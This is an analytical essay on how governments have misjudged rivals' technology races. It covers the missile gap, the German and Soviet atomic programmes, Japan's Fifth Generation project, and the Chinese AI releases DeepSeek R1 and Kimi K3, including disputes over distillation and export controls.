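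The agencies also had money at stake. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force wanted, while a small one would leave more of the budget for the Army and Navy. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* described three possible Soviet programmes, and dissenting agencies attached 36 footnotes. The table gives the main forecasts of ICBM launchers. The August 1960 estimate's figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

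| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
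| September 1961 | Majority | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | 250 |
| **Later count** | | **4** | **91** |

The Army's and Navy's forecasts were the most accurate until September 1961, but they too suited the services' budgets. The Navy was nearly right about missiles because it habitually doubted Soviet ability, a habit that also made it badly wrong about the atomic bomb. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded one.

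The Army had a better argument. In spring 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. The Army's intelligence chief wrote that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates. Other agencies answered that American aircraft had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence when it covers more of the area. Analysts later judged that a typical site had eight launchers, so 160 launchers would need about 20 sites. If those sites were scattered at random across the likely areas, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, with 5 percent of the areas photographed, and about one in a million with half of them photographed. Real sites are not placed at random, and cloud or camouflage can hide them, but this difference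 in coverage is why both sides had a case in early 1960 and only one did by late 1961.

Politics made the estimates harder to correct. In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. This was a better approach, but senators suspected the administration had changed its method to hide a danger. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator, had heard that the CIA was concealing Soviet missile tests. His informant worked for Convair, which made America's Atlas ICBMs and stood to sell more of them.

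Secrecy misled the experts as well. RAND's strategists tested whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets attacked with 150 or 250 ICBMs instead of 500, and thought this left plenty of room for error. But they got their figures from the Air Force and did not know that some agencies were forecasting only 50.

### What the photographs showed

American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test ranges since the late 1950s, but not most of the places where the Soviets might deploy missiles. Soviet protests led President Eisenhower to halt the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites, which ended the flights for good. In August, the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

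By the summer of 1961 the satellites had ruled out many suspected sites and found three ICBM complexes under construction. Their launch pads resembled a test-range pad that the Soviets had designed for a new, smaller missile, which was still being tested. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

In September the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Their forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 proved right. The Air Force disagreed with the lower figure and put the number at about 50 in mid-1961. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. It was inferring capability from behaviour while the Soviet leader was acting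 as if he had missiles he lacked.

### Capacity is not a plan

Cabell (1961), then acting director of the CIA, explained the mistake to President Kennedy in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*. Analysts had assumed that the Soviets were steadily deploying their first ICBM. In fact, Soviet leaders had realized it was too cumbersome and chosen to deploy only a few while developing a better one, "even though they had the capability" to deploy many more. The missile needed huge launch facilities, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long.

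The estimates of Soviet capacity may therefore have been roughly correct. The error was to assume that the Soviets planned to build as many missiles as they could. Analysts made this assumption because they believed the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy America's bombers in a surprise attack and would build as many missiles as that required. In 1960 they tried to calculate the number, but small changes in their assumptions changed the answer too much for it to be useful. They gave too little weight to the simpler possibility that the Soviets would wait for a missile worth deploying.

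The Soviets were building other missiles in large numbers. In September 1961 American analysts estimated that they had 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of Europe. The number was the same as in the previous estimate, but the analysts were now more confident in it. These missiles were a real threat to America's allies, so an official who concluded from the mistaken missile-gap estimates that the Soviets were not arming would also have been wrong.

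### The German bomb

Fear of a rival's weapon had an even larger effect during the Second World War. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe, among them Leo Szilard, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Their fear was a main reason for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one. In 1944 the project cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product.

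Germany did have a nuclear research programme, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against an all-out effort. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The Allies sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, across Europe behind their armies to find out how far German research had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team found papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which persuaded its scientists that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. In April 1945 the team found a small experimental reactor at Haigerloch, in southern Germany, that had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

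The project continued after its original reason was gone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left around the end of 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Almost none of his colleagues followed, even after Germany surrendered.

### Threats that analysts missed

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a document from about 1948 published by the Atomic Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts had so little information that they projected Soviet progress from American, British and Canadian experience. That method left out espionage, and according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, analysts did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated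 the Manhattan Project.

They also overlooked evidence that their own side had collected. CIA agents had obtained details of calcium production in Soviet-occupied Germany, and this kind of calcium was used to make uranium metal. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the CIA's analytic office failed to consider these details. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) describes how the office had cut itself off from almost the whole defence and foreign policy establishment.

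The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. On September 20, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. The CIA's director argued that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months", but he was counting from the earliest possible date. The most probable date was off by almost four years.

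Later missile estimates were also too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* recounts that analysts in the 1960s did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. By October 1972, the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* put the Soviet total at 1,527 ICBM launchers. Officials who had learned from 1961 that forecasts of Soviet missile numbers run high would have been unprepared for this growth.

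The Soviet Union and Western governments misjudged each other over biological weapons. President Nixon renounced America's biological weapons in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. Soviet officials appear to have wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating, so they secretly expanded their own programme until it was the largest in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

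### Should claims of an AI race arouse suspicion?

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, applies this history to AI. It argues that brilliant and well-meaning people twice believed they were in a desperate race, brought terrible weapons into the world sooner by hurrying to build them, and later found that the rival had not been racing. Software may be even easier to misjudge, since outsiders have trouble verifying it. The article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to copy it. Khrushchev similarly exaggerated the Soviet Union's missile capabilities.

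Some of the article's details are weaker than its main point. It repeats former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets "exactly four" ICBMs. The declassified text gives a range of 10 to 25, and the figure of four comes from later analysis. The United States had also begun work on the Atlas missile years before Sputnik, so the scare sped up the American ICBM program but did not start it. The article also describes the lead that America and its allies held in AI chips, research and talent as reassuring. That lead had not kept the models far apart by March 2026, when the best Chinese model was only slightly behind the best American one on Arena.

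Christian Ruhl, a Founders Pledge researcher who co-wrote the *Bulletin* article, had himself raised the main objection to this kind of argument. Replying to an online essay about the same two cases, he suspected it of hindsight bias. People in 1939 or 1957 did not know how events would turn out and had to weigh what would happen if their worst fears were true. A Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb might have let Hitler dominate Europe permanently. That would have been so much worse than building a bomb unnecessarily that even a small chance of it could justify the project. The *Bulletin* article accepts that the scientists were right to press for the project in 1942.

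Hindsight also affects which cases people remember. The bomber gap, the missile gap and the German bomb became famous because the alarms were false, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is another example. The rival really was racing in other cases, including the Soviet atomic bomb, the missile build-up of the 1960s, Biopreparat and, as Ruhl mentions, thermonuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the Soviets had a thermonuclear weapon nine months after the first American test. These cases don't show how often claims of a race are true, because nobody chose them at random. To find that out, someone would have to collect every serious claim of a technology race over several decades, including the forgotten ones, and check each against what the rival was doing.

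Without such a study, the record does not support a general rule of doubting claims of a race, because doubt would have served officials well in 1958 but badly in 1949. It better supports two narrower conclusions. Officials should find out whether an alarming number describes what a rival could do or what it is doing, and they should be ready to change course when better evidence arrives, which the Manhattan Project's leaders did not do in late 1944.

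Officials can also choose responses that help regardless of the threat's exact size. Dispersing bombers and putting missiles in submarines made American forces harder to destroy whether the Soviets had four ICBMs or 400, while building missiles to match a forecast makes sense only if the forecast is right.

### Nothing like Corona for AI

Satellites dispelled the belief in a missile gap by showing that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs. ICBM complexes were large and fixed and needed railway lines, so satellite photographs that covered enough ground could rule out a large force. Atomic tests could also be detected, because they released radioactive debris that aircraft could collect thousands of kilometres away.

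AI has no close equivalent. Satellites can photograph data centres, and analysts can estimate chip supplies, but both measure capacity, the kind of evidence that misled analysts in 1958. Neither shows what the chips are doing. Analysts can at least download and test many Chinese models, though not the unreleased ones, whereas their predecessors never got to examine a Soviet ICBM.

Biological weapons may be the closer comparison. A vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. Photographs alone could not reveal what Biopreparat was doing, and it took a defector who had worked there to expose it. For AI, the equivalent would be a source inside a laboratory, or an agreement that let inspectors check what the chips in a building were computing. A single visit would not be enough, since the owner could switch the chips to other work within days.

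## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. Many Americans took it for a bid to dominate the computer industry, and the US government, partly in response, spent about a billion dollars on its own programme. The episode is the closest precedent for today's assessments of China, because the technology in dispute was AI and the rival had published its plans.

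### What the ministry planned

MITI wanted computers that would process knowledge, in the form of facts and rules, rather than the numbers and records that most computers of the time processed. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. If a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. A useful system might have to search thousands of rules, so the engineers planned to divide the work among many processors running in parallel.

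In *The Fifth Generation*, a column in the magazine Compute!, Thornburg (1983) estimated that the big computers of the day could make at most 100,000 inferences per second and an Apple II home computer about 100. The Japanese target was 100 million to a billion inferences per second. The finished machines were also meant to understand speech and pictures and translate between languages. MITI allowed three years for early research, four for building the parts and three for a working prototype.

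A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the project under Kazuhiro Fuchi, a government researcher. When John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, visited, he found about 40 engineers and scientists, all under 35 and on three-year loan from computer companies. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) called this a tiny part of Japan's total computer effort, though MITI planned to expand it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the eventual cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. By comparison, IBM spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982 alone.

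### What American observers concluded

*The Fifth Generation* (1983), the book McCarthy was reviewing, did most to spread the alarm. In it, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that Japan would largely succeed and that the United States would fall behind unless it organised a similar effort. In a New York Times review, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) described their forecast that knowledge would become a form of wealth like land, labour and capital, and that America might become "the first great post-industrial agrarian society". They proposed a national centre for knowledge technology. According to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, people on Capitol Hill regarded the book as a must-read.

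Feigenbaum and McCorduck also argued that even if Japan missed its targets, it would probably achieve enough to make competing with it pointless. That made their warning very hard to refute, because delays and failures at ICOT would not have counted against it.

Feigenbaum had close contacts in Japan and knew the project better than most Americans. He also had a stake in the American response, because he had helped found Teknowledge, an expert-systems company that the American programme later funded. Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. His warning could still have been right, but his stake was a reason to get a second opinion from someone who knew the field.

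Some observers also confused the Fifth Generation project with a separate MITI programme to build supercomputers, which do fast numerical calculation. Multinational Monitor (1984), for example, listed supercomputers among the Fifth Generation project's goals. The evidence of a Japanese challenge was firmer in supercomputers. A US government panel noted in *FCCSET Panel on Supercomputers* that Nippon Electric claimed a peak speed of 1,300 million operations per second for a machine due in 1985, compared with a projected 800 million for the American Cray-2. These were the makers' own figures, but they described particular machines with delivery dates. A reader who confused the two programmes could take Japan's skill at building supercomputers as evidence that it could also build machines that reason.

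### What the United States spent

Robert Kahn ran computing research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new technology for the Pentagon. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and he suggested a large new programme in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its own. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the proposal he wrote a year later. In it, he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology and had overtaken America in memory chips within a decade.

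His director, Robert Cooper, was less worried. Cooper thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation, and he did not see the project as a major threat, partly because of the technical path Japan had chosen. But he did see it as a way to get money from Congress. By May 1983 Kahn had named the Soviet Union, not Japan, in his draft as the rival that made the programme necessary, though he still called it "a fifth generation activity". The named rival had changed much more than the research had, which suggests that neither threat was the main reason for wanting the programme.

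The plan that resulted, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for combat pilots and a system to help manage an aircraft carrier group in battle. It budgeted $50 million for the first year, $95 million for the second and $150 million for the third, and estimated a five-year total of about $600 million. Roland and Shiman put the final cost of this programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, at just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. That was about 2.4 times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation.

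American companies organised as well. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called a meeting of 18 industry leaders in Florida, partly because of alarm about Japan. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium whose members shared the cost of research and could use the results first. It opened in September 1983 with 19 members and spent about $300 million over the next eight years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because the Justice Department had recently investigated both for monopoly. In 1984 Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research, and by 1991 companies had registered more than 173 consortia.

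### What Japan had built by 1992

ICOT built the hardware it had said it would build. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes five models of parallel inference machine, including one with 512 processors and another with 256, and calls the system the fastest and largest of its kind in the world. ICOT's researchers also wrote software for it, including programs for legal reasoning and theorem proving.

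Few people wanted to use the machines. Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist who had worked with ICOT at the start, assessed the results in June 1992. He concluded in *Report* (Shapiro 1992) that ICOT had reached its technological goals and shown that logic programming was practical, but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives. One reason was that ICOT had developed its applications in an artificial setting, not with people who needed them.

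Ordinary computers had also improved faster than the planners expected. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, a specialized machine that starts with a tenfold speed advantage loses it in less than seven years, and the project lasted longer than that. Commercial workstations repeatedly outperformed the ones ICOT designed, and they also overtook the specialized AI computers that American companies made.

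The software had a deeper problem. ICOT started from Prolog, a logic language in which a program can try one rule and, if it leads nowhere, go back and try another. This is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so ICOT moved to languages in which the machine commits to a rule once it has chosen it. Programs then ran in parallel more easily, but they lost much of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

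Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces the New York Times story about the project's end. The story reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give the software away to anyone, including foreigners. Fuchi said that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had not achieved its grand goals.

Japan still gained from the project. The New York Times credited it with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. Ishikawa says the project employed around 100, so the larger figure probably includes people in companies and universities. Philip Treleaven, another foreign evaluator, thought the planning was the most valuable part. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he says the planners gathered Japan's leading experts, collected information from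 the best people worldwide, agreed on where computing was going and passed the result to Japanese industry.

### Three judgements in one

The American alarm combined three judgements that each needed different evidence: that Japan was spending heavily, that its approach would work, and that success would bring dominance.

Foreign observers had good evidence of Japan's spending, since Japan had announced a budget and opened an institute they could visit. In January 1984 *Multinational Monitor* put the cost at $450 million, close to the eventual total. It also expected most of the money to come from companies, whereas *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) describes the project as basic research with government funding. The difference matters because companies that risk their own money on an approach presumably expect it to sell, while a ministry may have other reasons to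 pay.

In 1983, McCarthy had little doubt that ICOT could build parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. But he doubted that it could make them intelligent within ten years, because some of the goals needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked at ICOT who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". Common sense was McCarthy's own field, so he may have been quick to notice its absence, but both of his judgements proved correct.

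The evidence that success would bring dominance was the weakest. It consisted mostly of analogies with cars and memory chips, where Japanese companies had beaten American ones. But those companies had made existing products better or more cheaply, while ICOT had to invent a product and then find buyers for it. McCarthy objected to talk of a battle to the death that only one country's computer industry could survive. Nothing about ICOT's budget or machines could show that the market had room for only one winner.

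There was also evidence about what Japan wanted. Shapiro quotes his own account from ten years earlier, in which he listed the project's aims as including raising Japan's prestige, answering the accusation that it exploited foreign knowledge without contributing any, and sharing the results internationally. Japan also invited Britain to take part. Nakamura and Shibuya go further, saying that industrial competitiveness was never the goal. That is hard to accept completely, since MITI existed to promote industry and the project's planners sent their plan to Japanese companies. But Japan offered from the start to share the results, so the offer was not just an excuse for commercial failure.

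Treating the three judgements as one makes a threat look more probable than it is. To take invented numbers, suppose an official in 1983 was 95 percent sure that Japan was spending heavily, gave the approach a 40 percent chance of working if so, and gave success a 30 percent chance of bringing dominance. The probability of all three was then 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.30, or about 11 percent. Strong evidence of spending can therefore lead analysts to overlook how weak the case for dominance is. Many readers of MITI's plan assumed that Japan would achieve what it planned, much as analysts in the missile gap had assumed that the Soviet Union planned to build as many missiles as it could.

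### Whether the response was worth the money

Even an 11 percent risk can justify action if missing a real threat would do enough harm. The Strategic Computing Initiative also paid for research that was useful whatever Japan did. Roland and Shiman report that the initiative's work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded its goals, and that the initiative helped make computers with very large numbers of processors practical. It supported MOSIS, a service that let university researchers have their chip designs manufactured. DART, a planning program, helped the military organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Some said that DART alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the initiative. America's lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew over the decade, though other programmes and private companies deserve much of the credit, and Japan may have chosen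 the wrong approach anyway.

The programme did not achieve machine intelligence, its stated purpose. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant before either could do what the plan promised, though the navy received two useful planning systems. Some of the failures resembled Japan's. DARPA had also bet on expert systems and could not turn them into a general tool, and it bought special computers for AI just as researchers were switching to ordinary workstations.

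Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while the initiative spent huge sums on AI, and wonders what the initiative might have achieved by supporting networks instead. Kahn had wanted networking in the programme, but his colleague Barry Leiner kept it out until the late 1980s.

Japan's project was therefore a poor reason for an investment that was partly good. The most useful spending, on chip manufacture and research equipment, would have made sense without Japan's project. Alarm about the project helped persuade Congress to provide the money, but it also encouraged DARPA to promise spectacular machines by fixed dates. McCarthy had warned against a single government plan modelled on the Apollo moon programme, because nobody could predict which AI research would matter. He preferred to fund researchers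 who proposed their own goals.

### Plans and working models

China also has a plan, to lead the world in AI by 2030, and treating that goal as a forecast would repeat the mistake of 1983. But analysts now have much better evidence than a plan. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck published their book, ICOT was about a year old and had not yet built its parallel inference machines. Visitors could count the engineers and ask about their work, but they could not test a finished machine on a problem.

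Today analysts can test many Chinese models on the same problems as American ones. The tests mainly help with the second of the three judgements, whether the approach works, and they already show that Chinese developers can build capable systems. The failure of the Fifth Generation is therefore a poor reason to dismiss China's AI. But, as in 1983, analysts need separate evidence to judge whether equal or better models would bring dominance.

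## Two Chinese releases that surprised Washington: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, it roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's best public reasoning model, at competition mathematics and programming. Anyone could download R1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek also published its training method, which gave a model problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded correct answers. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning because these earned more reward.

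A week later, American investors panicked, fearing that cheap training would shrink the demand for chips. On January 27, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, the most any American company had ever lost in a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The Sputnik comparison is awkward because the satellite was a real achievement but also fed the false belief that the United States trailed the Soviet Union in missiles.

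### What $5.6 million paid for

Much of the shock over R1 came from a training cost of about $5.6 million, but DeepSeek had given that figure in December 2024 for V3, the general-purpose model from which it then built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips in V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips, on which the research firm SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

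Commentators often compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, but the first figure covers one training run and the second supports an entire business. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a fairer comparison that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars.

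People also drew opposite conclusions about American controls on chip exports. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 controls, and Washington banned its sale to China a year later. Critics said the controls had failed, or even backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip. Supporters answered that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so the later ban had not had time to work. They also noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban, not money. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, wanted tighter controls. R1 could not settle the argument, because neither side had said in advance what a Chinese company should be able to build by January 2025 if the controls were working.

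### Whether R1 should have been a surprise

Developers had been getting more out of each unit of computing for years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about 28 months before DeepSeek released V3. At that rate, matching GPT-4 should have taken about one-eleventh of the computing, since 2^(28/8) is about 11. V3 used about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and it was a better model. Amodei, looking at costs, also concluded that V3 was roughly in line with the trend. He thought the cost of a given ability fell about fourfold a year and that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older.

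There had also been warnings, since DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November 2024 and released V3 in December. The market fell only when DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart, which suggests that investors reacted to publicity as much as to new information.

The case that R1 was predictable has weaknesses. Epoch AI's estimate had a plausible range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so after 28 months a model using anywhere from a quarter to a fiftieth of GPT-4's computing would have been on trend. Amodei also made his comparison after the event. Most importantly, a trend for the whole field does not predict which country's companies will keep up with it, and many people had expected the chip controls to hold China's back. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 only about four months after it was first shown in September 2024. People who followed the field should mostly have expected V3's low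 cost, but they had good reason to be surprised by how quickly a Chinese company reproduced a new kind of model.

### How far one release should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the right size for a change of mind. Take an invented example in which an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is within six months of the United States in AI. A Chinese company then releases an impressive model. She judges that such a release was 80 percent likely if China is within six months, and 50 percent likely if it is further behind. Out of 100 such situations, China would be close in 30, and 24 of those would include the release. It would be further behind in 70, and 35 of those would include the release. So the release would occur in 59 situations, and China would be close in 24 of them:

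> P(close, given the release) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 41 percent

The estimate rises by only 11 points because the release was fairly likely either way, though a week of headlines may make the increase feel too small. To justify a jump to 80 percent, the analyst would have to believe that the release had less than a 9 percent chance of happening if China were further behind.

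The analyst can overshoot by reading the 80 percent as the chance that China is close given the release, when it is the chance of the release if China is close. She can also overshoot by counting the same news several times. She might update once for the release, again when share prices fall because of it, and a third time when a senator calls it alarming. If she treats each as fresh evidence of the same strength, her estimate rises from 41 percent after the first update to 52 and then 64, although she has learned nothing new about China's models since the first day.

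A period without an impressive release is also evidence. If no such model had appeared, the same numbers would have lowered her estimate from 30 percent to about 15. An analyst who raises her estimate after each release but leaves it unchanged between releases will end up too high, even if she adjusts correctly for every release.

### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said K3 performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, perhaps the best public model at the time. The Associated Press (2026) reported that K3 surprised the American technology industry. Gordon (2026) wrote in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to America's best for another six months.

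Share prices fell the next day, though by much less than in 2025. *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026) reported the fall shortly after the market opened, but the Nasdaq recovered a little and closed down 1.4 percent (CNN Newsource, *Wall Street Closes Lower as Nasdaq Leads Market Decline on July 17*, 2026). Nvidia was down more than 3 percent at one point and 1.2 percent at 2 p.m., compared with its 17 percent fall in January 2025. The falls were larger in Asia, where Taiwan's main index lost more than 6 percent. One of the biggest losers was Z.ai, a Chinese company with a competing model, which fell by almost 30 percent, so investors were evidently worried about competition from Moonshot as well as about American leadership.

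It is hard to say how much of the fall K3 caused. Chip shares had been dropping since late June, Alphabet had reportedly delayed an important model, and American attacks in Iran had pushed up the price of oil. By July 31 the S&P 500 was slightly above its July 17 close and the Nasdaq slightly below. *Wall Street climbs as Amazon soothes AI jitters* (Randewich, 2026) reported that strong results from Amazon and Microsoft had eased fears of overspending on data centres, but chip shares were still more than 20 percent below their June peak.

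Washington reacted within days. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called K3's first place in a ranking of coding models "concerning". Benzinga's *David Sacks, Bill Ackman Sound the Alarm on China's Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he blamed efforts to block new American data centres and proposals to make regulators approve advanced models before release. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's outputs. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that he also claimed Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used similar hardware in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

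Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted chips and may have used them to train K3. If Moonshot did use them, K3 shows that export controls can be evaded, but it is little evidence of what Chinese companies could do if the controls kept those chips from them.

### What distillation can and cannot explain

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. Companies often distil their own models to make small, cheap versions, but American companies forbid rivals to distil their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and in April 2026, according to Reuters (2026), the State Department ordered its diplomats to draw attention to the practice around the world.

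A Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, denied the accusation in an interview with Chinese state media on July 20, two days before Kratsios repeated it. A week later, China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that the charge lacked any evidence and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It called the accusations "hegemonic" and an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. It also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

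Some independent analysts made the same argument about timing. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research told Liu (2026), in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, that Moonshot would not have had time to train K3 on its rivals' latest models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 37 days before K3. Liu writes that most analysts found the accusation unlikely, but quotes only Sun on the point.

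Some evidence does support the distillation charge. The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3 identified itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. But a model could learn to do this from Claude's answers on public websites, and the behaviour does not show which version of Claude Moonshot used. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot in February of holding more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. That accusation supports the charge that Moonshot distilled Claude, but not that it distilled Fable, which was not yet on sale.

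In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the notice, the companies bought access through grey-market intermediaries, which hid where the requests came from, and spread their requests across pools of paid accounts to stay below usage limits. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3.

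This is compatible with Sun's point about timing. Developers spend months training a base model on huge amounts of text, then refine it on a much smaller set of examples. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers during refinement, after most of K3's training was over. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi takes roughly this view, judging that distillation clearly contributed to K3's performance but doesn't come close to fully explaining it. K3 was also far larger than earlier open models, which accounts for many of its gains.

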